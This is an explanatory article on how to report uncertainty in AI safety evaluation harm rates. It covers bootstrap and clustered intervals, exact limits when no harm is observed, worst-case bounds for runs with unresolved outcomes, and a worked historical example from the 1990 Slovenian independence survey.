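# Identification Uncertainty and Sampling Uncertainty in Reported Safety Estimates

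## What does the usual interval around a safety rate measure?

Developers and outside evaluators often test an AI system for safety by running it many times and counting how often something goes wrong. They publish the result as a rate, such as the share of runs that ended in harm, and the more careful ones put an interval around it. The rate can be wrong because the evaluators ran only some of the cases they care about, and other cases would have given a somewhat different number. It can also be wrong because nobody learned how some of the runs ended. The usual interval accounts for only the first of these errors.

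The example throughout is an invented test in which an evaluator runs an AI agent (a language model that can act through tools such as a browser or a command line) 1,000 independent times. Reviewers judge 860 runs safe and 40 harmful. They cannot classify the other 100, perhaps because a log ended early or the record fits both verdicts.

The *estimand* is the quantity that the evaluator wants to know, here the share of all runs that end in harm, where "all runs" means every run of this kind that the agent might make. The 1,000 runs are the *sample*, and an *estimate* is a number that the evaluator computes from the sample to approximate the estimand. Each of the 100 unresolved runs has an *unobserved outcome*, which means that the run was in the test but its result was not recorded, could not be judged or never occurred.

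*Sampling uncertainty* arises because the evaluator drew only some cases, and it shrinks as the evaluator draws more. *Identification uncertainty* would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, because the data fit more than one value of the estimand. The 100 unresolved runs are one source of it, since they alone leave the harm rate within the test anywhere from 4% to 14%. The range would be just as wide with ten thousand runs if a tenth of them were unresolved.

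Analysts commonly drop the unresolved runs to get a single number from such a test. This gives the *complete-case estimate*, the rate among runs with a known outcome, which is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. The usual interval is also calculated from those 900 runs.

### Redrawing the runs

An evaluator who wanted to see how much the 4.4% owes to the luck of the draw could repeat the whole test a few thousand times and watch the estimate move. Nobody can afford that. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a substitute that needs only the sample already in hand. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, treated the sample as if it were the population and drew new samples from it. The name stuck, and a *bootstrap interval* is the range that comes out of the redrawing. For the example the steps are these:

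1. List the 900 resolved runs, with a 1 for each of the 40 harmful runs and a 0 for each of the 860 safe ones.
2. Pick one run at random, note its label, put it back, and go on until there are 900 labels. Some runs turn up two or three times, and about 37% of them do not turn up at all.
3. Divide the number of 1s by 900. One redraw might contain 43 harmful runs, which makes 4.8%, and the next 35, which makes 3.9%.
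4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the resulting rates and take the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile.

Putting each run back matters. Without it every redraw would return the same 900 runs and the same 4.4%.

In the example, the low percentile falls at 28 harmful runs and the high percentile at 52 or 53, depending on the simulation's random draws. This gives an interval of about 3.1% to 5.8%.

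For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the bootstrap can be worked out by hand. Efron used this case as his simplest illustration and showed that if the observed rate is x in a sample of n, the redrawn rates scatter around x with variance x(1 − x)/n. Here the square root of that variance, the *standard error*, is √(0.044 × 0.956 / 900), or 0.69 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of 4.4% again gives 3.1% to 5.8%. This is the textbook interval, which rests on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent cases follow a bell curve. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, regards bootstrapping as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Safety tests often have a complicated sampling scheme, as described below, so the bootstrap is still useful for them.

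### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval from 3.1% to 5.8%, and that interval either contains its target or doesn't. If many evaluators each drew a fresh sample from the same population and computed an interval this way, 95% of their intervals should contain the target. The share that does is called *coverage*. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace this definition to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who stressed that coverage applies to a long sequence of valid intervals and not to any single one.

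The same figure does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true harm rate lies between 3.1% and 5.8%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this sort widespread and persistent, even among people with advanced statistical training. An analyst who wants a probability for the harm rate needs a Bayesian *credible interval*, which is calculated by updating a prior distribution (how plausible each rate was before the test) with the data.

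If the evaluator ran a second test of the same size, its estimate would fall inside the first test's 95% interval in only about 83% of such pairs. Expecting 95% is another misreading of the interval. Both estimates vary from sample to sample, so their difference has a standard error √2 times as large as either one's.

Greenland and his co-authors point out that, even when the interval is read correctly, its coverage figure holds only if every assumption behind the calculation holds. They note that this applies to so-called non-parametric methods too, which still assume random sampling or randomization. The bootstrap, one of these methods, doesn't need normally distributed data, but it does need the cases to be something like a random draw from the population of interest. Miller makes this assumption openly when he supposes that the questions in an evaluation came at random from a "hypothetical,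 infinite, unseen" larger population. But few people who build a set of test tasks sample them from a larger population; they write them or collect what they can find.

The interval's coverage also depends on sample size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluation datasets of 3 to 100 questions with a known true success rate, computed intervals by several methods, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. In small samples, both the central-limit interval and the bootstrap contained it less often than they should have. At 100 questions, the 95% central-limit interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, an old formula for proportions that does not centre on the observed rate, did much better, and so did a simple Bayesian interval. With 900 runs and 40 harms, the choice of method matters little;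 the Wilson interval is about 3.3% to 6.0%.

### What the redrawing holds fixed

Every redraw copies something from the original test without questioning it, and whatever it copies adds nothing to the width of the interval.

The bootstrap copies each run's recorded label, whether or not it is correct. If reviewers wrongly marked ten safe runs as harmful, those runs would count as harmful in every redraw they enter. The true count of harmful runs among the 900 would be 30, a rate of 3.3%, but the bootstrap interval would still sit around 4.4%. The size of this problem in practice depends on how well anyone has checked the labels. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether models with vision put people or property at risk when they control a robot, in scenes where an innocent instruction hides a hazard. In the settings without a simulator, a second language model judges the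 answers. Alt checked 50 of that judge's 12,658 verdicts by hand and agreed with 48. However, an unsafe-action rate counts the unsafe verdicts, and the judge had scored only three of the 50 answers unsafe. Alt disagreed with two of those three. He concedes that the check is weak evidence about the judge's unsafe verdicts. His bootstrap intervals take all the verdicts as given, as such intervals normally do.

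The rule for dropping cases is also fixed. The redraws in the example start from the 900 resolved runs, so they never contain any of the other 100. Redrawing from all 1,000 runs gives practically the same interval if each redraw then drops its own unresolved runs, about 100 of them, and takes the rate among the rest. This reflects chance variation in how many runs go unresolved, but adds no information about how any of them ended. SayDo also excludes some cases. In one task the robot is supposed to knock over a bacterial culture during an earlier step, and two of the six models declined that step, so the hazard never arose. Alt left out those 40 episodes and reports doing so. Resampling the remaining 11,480 episodes cannot determine whether an agent that avoids the dangerous situation should count as safe or be excluded, because that is a decision about the estimand.

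Redrawing also leaves the pool of tasks unchanged. A redraw can include one task three times and leave out another, but if the test had no task in which the agent handles someone's medical records, no redraw will have one either.

### Several runs of the same task

The 1,000 runs in the example are independent. Many real tests instead use a modest number of tasks and run each one several times. An agent that does harm on a task once will often do it again on the same task, so a second run gives less new information than a run on a new task would.

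Suppose instead that the 900 resolved runs are ten runs on each of 90 tasks, and that the agent does harm every time on four tasks and never on the other 86. The rate is still 40 out of 900, or 4.4%, and an evaluator who redraws single runs still gets an interval of 3.1% to 5.8%. That interval is too narrow because it counts each task as ten separate observations, when the test has in effect only 90 observations, four of them bad. Redrawing whole tasks, each with all ten of its runs, corrects this. A redraw might then contain one bad task or seven, counting repeats, and the interval widens to about 1.1% to 8.9%.

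That is the extreme case. At the other end, runs of the same task resemble one another no more than runs of different tasks do, and both ways of redrawing give about the same answer. The formula counterpart of this method is the *clustered standard error*, which Miller describes as a sliding scale between the two ends. He reports where some evaluations of Anthropic's models fall on that scale. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of several hundred passages of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the naive 0.44. On MGSM, which presents each school mathematics problem in many languages, the factor was 1.88. On the reading test RACE-H, it was 1.10. There seems to be no way to guess the factor in advance, so it has to be calculated from the data.

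SayDo shows the effect on a safety measure. Each model attempted each of the eleven tasks ten times in every setting. Pooled over the models, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% when a model only answered a chat question about a robot to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm. Alt resampled whole tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's episodes together, and got an interval of 22 to 43 points around the 33-point difference. Treating the episodes as independent would have given roughly 28 to 38 points, based on the counts he reports per task. Both intervals support the conclusion that the rate rises, but the second is less than half as wide and understates the uncertainty.

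Alt notes that a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks tends to overstate precision when there are few tasks, and eleven is a small sample however many episodes each task has. He therefore computed a second, more conservative interval from the eleven per-task differences. The two methods disagreed about one comparison, between answering about an image and writing out a plan of robot commands, and he did not treat that difference as established. Noticing that runs are grouped is harder than finding software to compute the intervals, since *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that redraws whole groups and also computes Wilson and exact intervals.

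### A fixed set of questions and a wider population

Redrawing tasks makes sense only if other tasks could have been in the test. But a developer may only want to know whether the new version of an agent does better than the old one on these 90 tasks. The population is then all the runs that the agent might make on those 90, and the right redraw keeps every task and resamples only the runs within it. In the altered example, four tasks always end in harm and 86 never do, so every redraw gives exactly 4.4%, which is odd but correct as a calculation.

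In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions of the same kind that could have been included. The analysis used 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. The best estimates of the two quantities can be nearly the same, but their intervals differ because generalized accuracy has additional uncertainty from which questions happened to be included.

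Miller's notation makes the reason visible. Write the score on a question as x + ε, where x is the model's long-run average on that question and ε is the luck of one answer. With n questions, the variance of the average score is

(variance of x across questions + average variance of ε) / n.

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the randomness of the answers. For a fixed set of questions, the first term drops out. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. With one answer per question, the interval for the wider population is then 22% wider than the interval for the fixed set. With ten answers per question, the second term shrinks to a tenth of its size while the first is unchanged, and the population interval is almost two and a half times as wide as the fixed-set interval. More answers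 to the same questions can make the fixed-set interval arbitrarily narrow, but they narrow the population interval much less.

NIST's *New Report*, the institute's own summary, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The simple textbook interval was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. So if two evaluators with the same data didn't name the estimand, the first could truthfully report that one model beats another, and the second that no difference was detected. Keller and colleagues favour a regression model that estimates a difficulty for each question, which narrows the interval for generalized accuracy but requires further assumptions.

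*Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, says that we almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark and report the score because we expect it to generalize. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes the aim as measuring performance on tasks like those in the benchmark, though common practice is to report only the average over its items. I think the case for estimating performance on similar tasks is even stronger for safety, since the agent will not meet the 90 test tasks again once it is in use. Even generalized accuracy, though, applies only to questions similar to those in the set.

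### When no harm occurs

The bootstrap fails when tests find no harm, which is the result safety testers hope for. Suppose an evaluator runs 59 tests and records no harm. All 59 labels are zero, so every redraw contains only zeros, every recomputed rate is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The textbook formula gives the same interval, because x(1 − x)/n is zero when x is zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this interval wrongly suggests certainty.

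If the true harm rate were p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs would be (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can exclude it at the 95% level. The exact upper limit is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n. For 59 runs, the exact limit is 4.95%.

| Runs, all without harm | Bootstrap interval | Exact one-sided 95% upper limit |
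|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0% to 0% | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0% to 0% | 1.00% |
| 900 | 0% to 0% | 0.33% |
| 2,995 | 0% to 0% | 0.10% |

To keep the upper limit below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 runs if none are harmful and 93 if one is.

Bootstrap intervals can also fail when the true harm rate is above zero. If an agent's true harm rate is 1% and each test has 100 runs, about 37% of tests will record no harm. Each of those tests will produce a bootstrap interval of zero width that misses the true rate, so the "95%" interval's coverage is at most 63%. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so their average figures, if anything, overstate how well the bootstrap works for rare harms.

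Published safety claims seem to run into this limit fairly often. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test to decide whether a number of trials with few or no successes is enough to conclude that the true rate is below a given threshold. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the findings' own policy claims. They also describe a sequential procedure, which checks the evidence as the trials come in and needs up to 40% fewer of them on average when the capability is absent.

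Larger clean records can also be weaker evidence than they look. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how well 520 trials without a harmful output distinguish a system that does harm once in 1,000 trials from one that does so once in 2,000. The clean record is 0.77 times as likely under the worse rate as under the better one, which hardly changes anyone's opinion. One harmful output in the 520 would have been 1.54 times as likely under the worse rate, which is somewhat stronger evidence but still modest. Similarly, the exact limit from 520 clean trials excludes only rates above about 0.6%, and both of these rates are far below that.

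Exact limits fix the calculation when no harms are observed, but they still assume independent runs and correct labels. An evaluator who has dropped the unresolved runs computes the limits from the rest. Like the bootstrap, exact limits measure how far the estimate would move if the same procedure were repeated on new cases. In the example, that procedure includes the same reviewers, the same pool of tasks and the same practice of dropping runs the reviewers cannot resolve. As the number of runs grows, the interval narrows around the harm rate among resolvable runs, which is the estimand only if unresolved runs end in harm as often as the others.

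## What can be known when some outcomes were never observed?

Nobody knows how many of the 100 unresolved runs in the example ended in harm, but the number must be between 0 and 100. Those two extremes limit what the harm rate can be.

Every run is either resolved or unresolved, so the harm rate is the sum of two parts:

harm rate = (share resolved × harm rate among resolved runs) + (share unresolved × harm rate among unresolved runs).

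The evaluator has three of these four numbers. Nine tenths of the runs are resolved, 40 of those 900 are harmful, and a tenth of the runs are unresolved. The resolved part comes to 40 out of 1,000, or 0.04. If u stands for the harm rate among unresolved runs, then

harm rate = 0.04 + 0.10u.

Since u is a rate, it lies between 0 and 1. If no unresolved run ended in harm, the harm rate is 4%, and if all of them did, it is 14%. Econometricians call these limits *worst-case bounds*. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a survey of thirty years of work on such problems, derives them the same way for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. An *identification interval* is the range of values of the estimand that fit the observed data and the stated assumptions. The worst-case bounds give the widest such interval, because the analyst assumes nothing about the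 unresolved runs.

The evaluator also cannot rule out any value between the two ends. For example, a harm rate of 7% would mean that 30 of the unresolved runs ended in harm, which is consistent with the data. The interval has no confidence level like the bootstrap's 95%. Its midpoint, 9%, is not a best guess. It would be correct if half of the unresolved runs ended in harm, which is more than eleven times the rate among the resolved ones. The endpoints have some sampling error, since another 1,000 runs would give slightly different shares.

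### More runs of the same kind

The width of the bounds always equals the unresolved share, here ten percentage points, whatever the number of runs. Suppose the evaluator repeats the test on a hundred times the scale and finds the same shares:

| | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 860 | 86,000 |
| Harmful | 40 | 4,000 |
| Unresolved | 100 | 10,000 |
| Bootstrap interval, resolved runs only | 3.1% to 5.8% | 4.3% to 4.6% |
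| Worst-case bounds | 4% to 14% | 4% to 14% |

The bootstrap interval shrinks to a tenth of its width, while the worst-case bounds stay the same. In the larger test, the bounds are nearly forty times as wide as the interval. The economist Charles Manski, who has worked on such identification problems for decades, writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that they are often the main difficulty in empirical research.

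Molinari adds that only a different and better kind of data can help, such as data with fewer missing outcomes. In the example, the evaluator could re-examine the existing logs instead of running the agent again. If reviewers recovered enough information to classify 60 of the 100 unresolved runs, 6 as harmful and 54 as safe, the test would have 46 harmful runs and 40 unresolved ones, and the bounds would narrow to 4.6% to 8.6%. The evaluator would learn less about the unresolved share from another 99,000 runs with the same logging.

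All of this assumes that harm is a yes-or-no outcome, or at least has a maximum. If the evaluator instead recorded the damage from each run in dollars, a single unresolved run might have cost any amount, so the average damage would have no upper bound. Molinari shows that the median and other quantiles can still have informative bounds. If a tenth of the runs are unresolved, the median damage over all runs must lie between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the damage in the resolved runs. Safety evaluators often most want to measure rare and severe damage, but the 95th percentile has no upper bound, because the unresolved runs make up more than 5% of the total and might all be worse than any resolved run.

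### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

To get a narrower interval from the same data, the evaluator has to assume something about the unresolved runs. In the approach Molinari describes, the evaluator starts with the data alone, then adds assumptions in steps and reports how each one changes the interval. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, describes the result as a menu of estimates, each based on a different set of assumptions. He notes that an analyst can also start with a model strong enough to give a single number, then relax the parts that seem doubtful.

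In the example, the natural way to state an assumption is to compare the unresolved runs with the resolved ones. If the unresolved runs are k times as harmful, then u is k × 4.44%, and

harm rate = 4.44% × (0.9 + 0.1k).

An evaluator might first assume that unresolved runs are at least as likely to be harmful as resolved ones, so that k is 1 or more. This seems reasonable if reviewers quickly settle routine runs and get stuck on ones where the agent did something strange. The assumption raises the lower end of the interval from 4% to 4.4% and leaves the upper end at 14%.

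But even this mild assumption can be wrong. Suppose runs are unresolved because their logs broke off early. Reviewers can still mark a run as harmful if its log shows harm before the break, but they can't mark it as safe if the log shows none, because harm may have come later. The unresolved runs are therefore those that were harmless up to the break, and they may well be less harmful than the others. Before assuming that k is at least 1, the evaluator needs to know why the reviewers couldn't reach a verdict.

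If the evaluator also assumes that unresolved runs are at most three times as harmful as resolved ones, u is at most 13.3% and the interval narrows to between 4.4% and 5.3%. This limit removes 8.7 of the 10 percentage points in the original interval, while the assumption that k is at least 1 removed only 0.4. An evaluator might take the limit from an earlier test in which someone traced the missing outcomes, or might choose it because it seems plausible. A limit of five would raise the upper end to 6.2%, and a limit of ten would raise it to 8.4%.

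The strongest assumption in common use is that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that unobserved outcomes have the same distribution as observed ones among cases with the same recorded features. The example has no recorded features, so under this assumption k is exactly 1 and the interval becomes a single number, 4.4%.

| Assumption about the unresolved runs | Harm rate among them | Harm rate among all runs |
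|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 4% to 14% |
| At least as harmful as resolved runs | 4.4% to 100% | 4.4% to 14% |
| Also at most three times as harmful | 4.4% to 13.3% | 4.4% to 5.3% |
| Missing at random | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The assumption in the last row of the table implies those above it, but not the reverse, so the assumptions become harder to defend as the interval narrows. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that conclusions become less believable as an analyst assumes more. He sees this as a dilemma, because assuming less makes the conclusions weaker. *Inference with Imputed Data* similarly says there is "no panacea for missing data", because an assumption that is credible in one setting may not be in another.

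### What missing at random requires

With no recorded features, assuming that outcomes are missing at random gives the same answer as dropping the unresolved runs. It is easy to conclude that the two are always equivalent, but they are not. Suppose the agent used a browser in 600 runs and a command line in the other 400:

| | Safe | Harmful | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 575 | 10 | 15 |
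| Command line | 285 | 30 | 85 |

Among resolved runs, the harm rate is 1.7% with a browser and 9.5% with a command line. If outcomes are missing at random given the tool, unresolved runs have the same harm rate as resolved runs with the same tool. The 15 unresolved browser runs then add about 0.3 expected harmful runs, and the 85 unresolved command-line runs add 8.1. Together with the 40 known harmful runs, this gives an overall harm rate of 4.8%. The complete-case estimate is lower, at 4.4%, because it drops the unresolved runs, which are mostly command-line runs and so have a higher harm rate.

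To justify dropping the unresolved runs, the evaluator would need the stronger assumption that outcomes are *missing completely at random*, meaning that whether a run goes unresolved is unrelated to its type or how it ended. The data can contradict that assumption, and here they do, since reviewers failed to resolve 2.5% of the browser runs and 21% of the command-line runs. The worst-case bounds are still 4% to 14%, because sorting the runs by tool does not resolve any of them.

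No amount of this kind of data can contradict the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. The evaluator learns from the test what shares of runs are resolved and safe, resolved and harmful, and unresolved, for each tool if needed. The harm rate among unresolved runs affects none of these shares. An evaluator who believes every unresolved run was safe would expect the same counts as one who believes every unresolved run was harmful, in this test and every repetition of it. For this reason, Molinari calls the assumption "non-refutable".

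Unobserved outcomes can affect an estimate of harm, as a drug study shows. Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (1998), in *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data*, analysed patients taking fluvoxamine for psychiatric symptoms. Doctors recorded at each visit whether the patient had side effects. Of 299 patients with a record from the first visit, 224 also had one from the last visit, and 78 of those 224 had side effects then. The other 75 had no record from the last visit. The complete-case rate is 34.8%, and the worst-case bounds, calculated as before, are 26% to 51%.

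One model assumed that dropping out depended only on a patient's side effects at the first visit, which means the outcomes are missing at random. Its predicted counts give a rate of about 36% at the last visit. Another model assumed that dropping out depended on side effects at the last visit itself, as it would if patients left because they felt ill, and its counts give about 41%. The two models fit the observed data equally well. A doctor may have good reasons to prefer one, but they have to come from knowledge of why patients leave such studies.

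### How the distinction got its names

Analysts computed bounds of this kind long before anyone studied them systematically. Molinari traces them to 1921, when Corrado Gini bounded the slope of a regression line whose variables contained measurement error. Tamer describes a similar result from 1934, in which Ragnar Frisch showed that the true slope had to lie in a "possibility set" and that the observed correlations gave no basis for choosing among the values in it. According to Tamer, this early work had almost no influence on empirical research before the 1990s, and most economists treated identification as all or nothing.

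Manski changed this in a series of papers that began in 1989 and 1990. Molinari recounts one of his first examples, which has the same structure as the test of the AI agent. A researcher interviews a random sample of homeless people and wants to know how likely they are to have a home six months later. By then the researcher can find only some of them. Interviewing more people at the start would improve the estimate for those who can be found, but would provide no information about the rest. Manski worked out the bounds that follow from the data alone, and he and others then studied what more could be learned by adding various assumptions. The field is now called *partial identification*.

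Statisticians arrived at a similar distinction, calling sampling uncertainty "imprecision" and identification uncertainty "ignorance". The 1998 workshop paper on the drug study already used these names, and Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001) brought them to a wider readership in *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete contingency tables*. They distinguished "imprecision due to finite sampling" from "ignorance due to incompleteness", and used "uncertainty" for the two combined. They called an identification interval an interval of ignorance. Their main example was a survey from Slovenia, which is useful because a vote a few weeks later came close to revealing the missing answers.

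### The Slovenian survey of 1990

In late 1990, Slovenia was part of Yugoslavia and about to vote on independence. About a month before the vote, the government added questions to a regular opinion survey, including whether respondents were in favour of independence and whether they would attend the plebiscite. The authorities had decided to count staying at home as a no, so the estimand was the share of voters who would both attend and vote yes.

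Many respondents answered "don't know" to one or both questions. The full table in Beunckens, Sotto and colleagues, in *An Integrated Sensitivity Analysis of the Slovenian Public Opinion Survey Data*, also includes a question about secession. Leaving that one out, the 2,074 respondents divide as follows:

| | For independence | Against | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attend | 1,439 | 78 | 159 |
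| Will not attend | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Don't know | 144 | 54 | 136 |

The lower bound counts only the 1,439 people who said yes to both questions, which is 69.4% of the sample. The upper bound also includes everyone who might be a yes on both: the 159 who would attend but had no answer on independence, the 144 who favoured independence but were unsure about attending, and the 136 who answered neither question. The total is 1,878 people, or 90.5%.

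Although 25% of respondents left at least one question open, the bounds are only 21 points apart, because 86 of these respondents had already ruled out a yes with the answer they did give. Of these, 32 would not attend and 54 were against independence, so their answer to the other question could not matter. The width of worst-case bounds is the share of cases whose *outcome* is open, which can be smaller than the share with something missing. An evaluator with incomplete logs can use this too, since a log with a gap may still be enough to determine whether the run did harm.

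The complete-case estimate ignores those 86 people. Among the 1,549 respondents who answered both questions, 1,439 gave two yeses, which is 92.9%. This exceeds the upper bound of 90.5%, so the survey's own answers rule it out. Beunckens, Sotto and colleagues (2009) stress in *A multifaceted sensitivity analysis of the Slovenian public opinion survey data* that the arithmetic is correct. The estimate is too high because dropping incomplete cases discards the information that some of them were certain noes.

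Putting the 86 back among the known outcomes gives 1,439 out of 1,635, or 88.0%. This estimate is inside the bounds, but it is also biased. One no settles a respondent's outcome, while a yes requires two answers, so noes are overrepresented among the known outcomes. Incomplete agent logs create the same bias, because one harmful action settles the verdict, while a safe verdict requires the whole record.

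Slovenia held the plebiscite on 23 December 1990, although some statistical papers date it to 1991. GOV.SI's *Invalid Ballot Papers Casted at the Plebiscite for the Slovenian Independence* (2022) gives the official result as 1,289,369 votes for independence, or 88.5% of everyone on the electoral roll. The worst-case bounds contain 88.5%, and the complete-case estimate is more than four percentage points too high.

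### How the models did

The worst-case interval is 21 points wide, and statisticians have tried to get more precise estimates by making assumptions about the missing answers. Rubin, Stern and Vehovar published such estimates in 1995, which Beunckens and colleagues report. Assuming that answers were missing at random, they estimated 89.2% from the two main questions and 88.3% when they also used the question about secession. Both estimates are within a point of the result. A second model, in which the chance of a "don't know" on a question depended on the respondent's true answer to it, gave 78.2%, which is ten points too low. Rubin, Stern and Vehovar concluded that missing at random may be a plausible assumption in this and similar cases.

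Beunckens and colleagues print the counts that a missing-at-random model fills in. Of the 159 people who would attend but had not answered the question on independence, the model counts 148 as yes voters. It does the same for about 142 of the 144 supporters of independence who were unsure about attending, and for 121 of the 136 people who answered neither question. In total, it assigns a yes to about 94% of the people whose outcome was open. Matching the plebiscite exactly would have required about 90%.

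Beunckens and colleagues compared nine models that made different assumptions about which answers could affect the chance of a "don't know". Four of them reproduced the survey's counts perfectly, so no test of fit could distinguish between them, but their estimates were 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%. The model that gave 76.4% counted only 3 of the 159 undecided attenders as yes voters, while the model that gave 86.7% counted 151.

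The four estimates also show the danger of treating the spread between a few models as the full range of possibilities. A careful analyst might have kept only the models that fit perfectly and reported 74.1% to 86.7%, which excludes the plebiscite result. Molenberghs and colleagues warned in 2001 that comparing results from a few plausible models can mislead in this way. They proposed models with slightly more parameters than the data can determine, so that each model gives an interval instead of a single number.

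Beunckens and colleagues applied this proposal to the survey. With one more parameter than the data could determine, one model gave an interval of 76.2% to 89.3%, which contains the plebiscite result. Another gave 76.6% to 88.3%, which narrowly excludes it. When they combined the extra freedom of both models, the interval was practically the same as the worst-case bounds. As in the example of the AI agent, removing an assumption widens the interval and lowers the risk of leaving out the truth.

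The case for the missing-at-random estimate in this survey is serious. For each of the four perfectly fitting models, Beunckens and colleagues constructed a missing-at-random counterpart with the same fit, and all four counterparts gave 89.2%. They also found that the estimates furthest below the plebiscite result depended heavily on a few respondents. They regard 89.2% as a sensible choice for these data. But they show that every model in which missingness depends on the unseen answers has such a counterpart, so a good fit can never establish that answers were missing at random. They urge caution about Rubin, Stern and Vehovar's general conclusion.

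That caution seems right. The plebiscite is a single case and an imperfect test, since people had a month to change their minds and what they told an interviewer may have differed from what they did. There is also no obvious reason why the answers of undecided Slovenian voters and the outcomes of AI agents with incomplete logs should be missing in the same way. An evaluator who assumes that outcomes are missing at random has to justify that assumption using what is known about the safety test.

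### The objection that the bounds are too wide

Many researchers dislike bounds. Manski reports strong reactions to partial identification, and says the main complaint is that weak assumptions usually give a range when people want a number. He quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who says most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as possible when the evidence entitles them to more. In the example, critics would object that an evaluator who reports a harm rate of 4% to 14% has reported almost nothing, and that 4.4% with a sensible assumption would be more useful. The success of the missing-at-random models in Slovenia gives some support to this objection.

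The interval's width is a result of the test, however. An evaluator who reports 4.4% gets a single number only by adding an assumption that the test cannot check, not by collecting better evidence. Scientists often defend such assumptions as simple, citing Occam's razor, but Manski says that he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Researchers don't have to stop at the worst-case bounds. Tamer says explicitly that partial identification does not confine them to minimal assumptions. Adding assumptions in steps lets readers see which one the estimate depends on most. In the example, it is the limit of three on how much more harmful the unresolved runs can be. A reader who doubts the figure of 5.3% can question that limit, replace three with another number, and recalculate. If the evaluator had published only the final estimate, the reader would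 have had to guess which assumption to question.

The bounds can also give people with opposite interests something to agree on. Suppose a developer assumes that all the unresolved runs were safe and reports 4%, while a critic assumes that they were all harmful and reports 14%. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes", where each side's assumptions lead it to a definite conclusion that contradicts the other's. Both sides should be able to accept that the data allow anything from 4% to 14%, and they can then argue about the unresolved runs, where they disagree.

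Sometimes the wide interval is enough to answer the question. The Slovenian plebiscite needed yes votes from more than half of all registered voters. The survey's lower bound, which required no assumption about what the undecided respondents would do, was 69.4%, far above that threshold. The 21 points between the bounds did not matter to someone who wanted to know only whether independence would pass. If an evaluator needs to know only whether an agent's harm rate is below 20%, bounds of 4% to 14% suggest that it is, with some allowance for sampling error. If the limit is 5%, the same bounds do not settle the question, and the decision depends on the consequences of being wrong.

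The objection is strongest when a large share of outcomes is missing. If reviewers could not resolve 600 of the 1,000 runs, the bounds would be 60 percentage points apart, and readers would learn very little about the harm rate from them. The evaluator could still calculate a complete-case estimate from the other 400 runs, but its usefulness would depend almost entirely on what readers believed about the missing 600.

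## Can one interval cover both kinds of uncertainty?

The bounds of 4% and 14% vary from sample to sample. If another 1,000 runs included 36 harmful and 108 unresolved ones, the bounds would be 3.6% and 14.4%. The identification interval of 4% to 14% allows for the unseen outcomes but not for this variation. A *combined interval* allows for both by extending the identification interval a little at each end.

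How far to extend the interval depends on the standard errors of its two ends. The lower end is the share of all runs known to be harmful, and the upper end is the share that are harmful or unresolved. Both are proportions of 1,000 runs, so their standard errors are √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or 0.62 percentage points, and √(0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000), or 1.10 points.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, give formulas that also work for graded outcomes, such as a severity score from 0 to 1. Write p for the share of runs that are resolved, and μ and σ² for the mean and variance of the outcome among them. With n runs,

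variance of the lower end = [σ²p + μ²p(1 − p)] / n

variance of the upper end = [σ²p + (1 − μ)²p(1 − p)] / n.

The p(1 − p) terms reflect chance variation in how many runs go unresolved. In the example, they contribute less than 1% of the variance at the lower end and about two thirds at the upper end, which is why the upper end is less precise.

### The true rate or the whole range

Before choosing how many standard errors to add, the evaluator has to decide whether the reported interval should cover the true harm rate or the whole identification interval. The identification interval is the range between the true bounds, which are the bounds that unlimited runs would give. The true harm rate is one number somewhere in that range.

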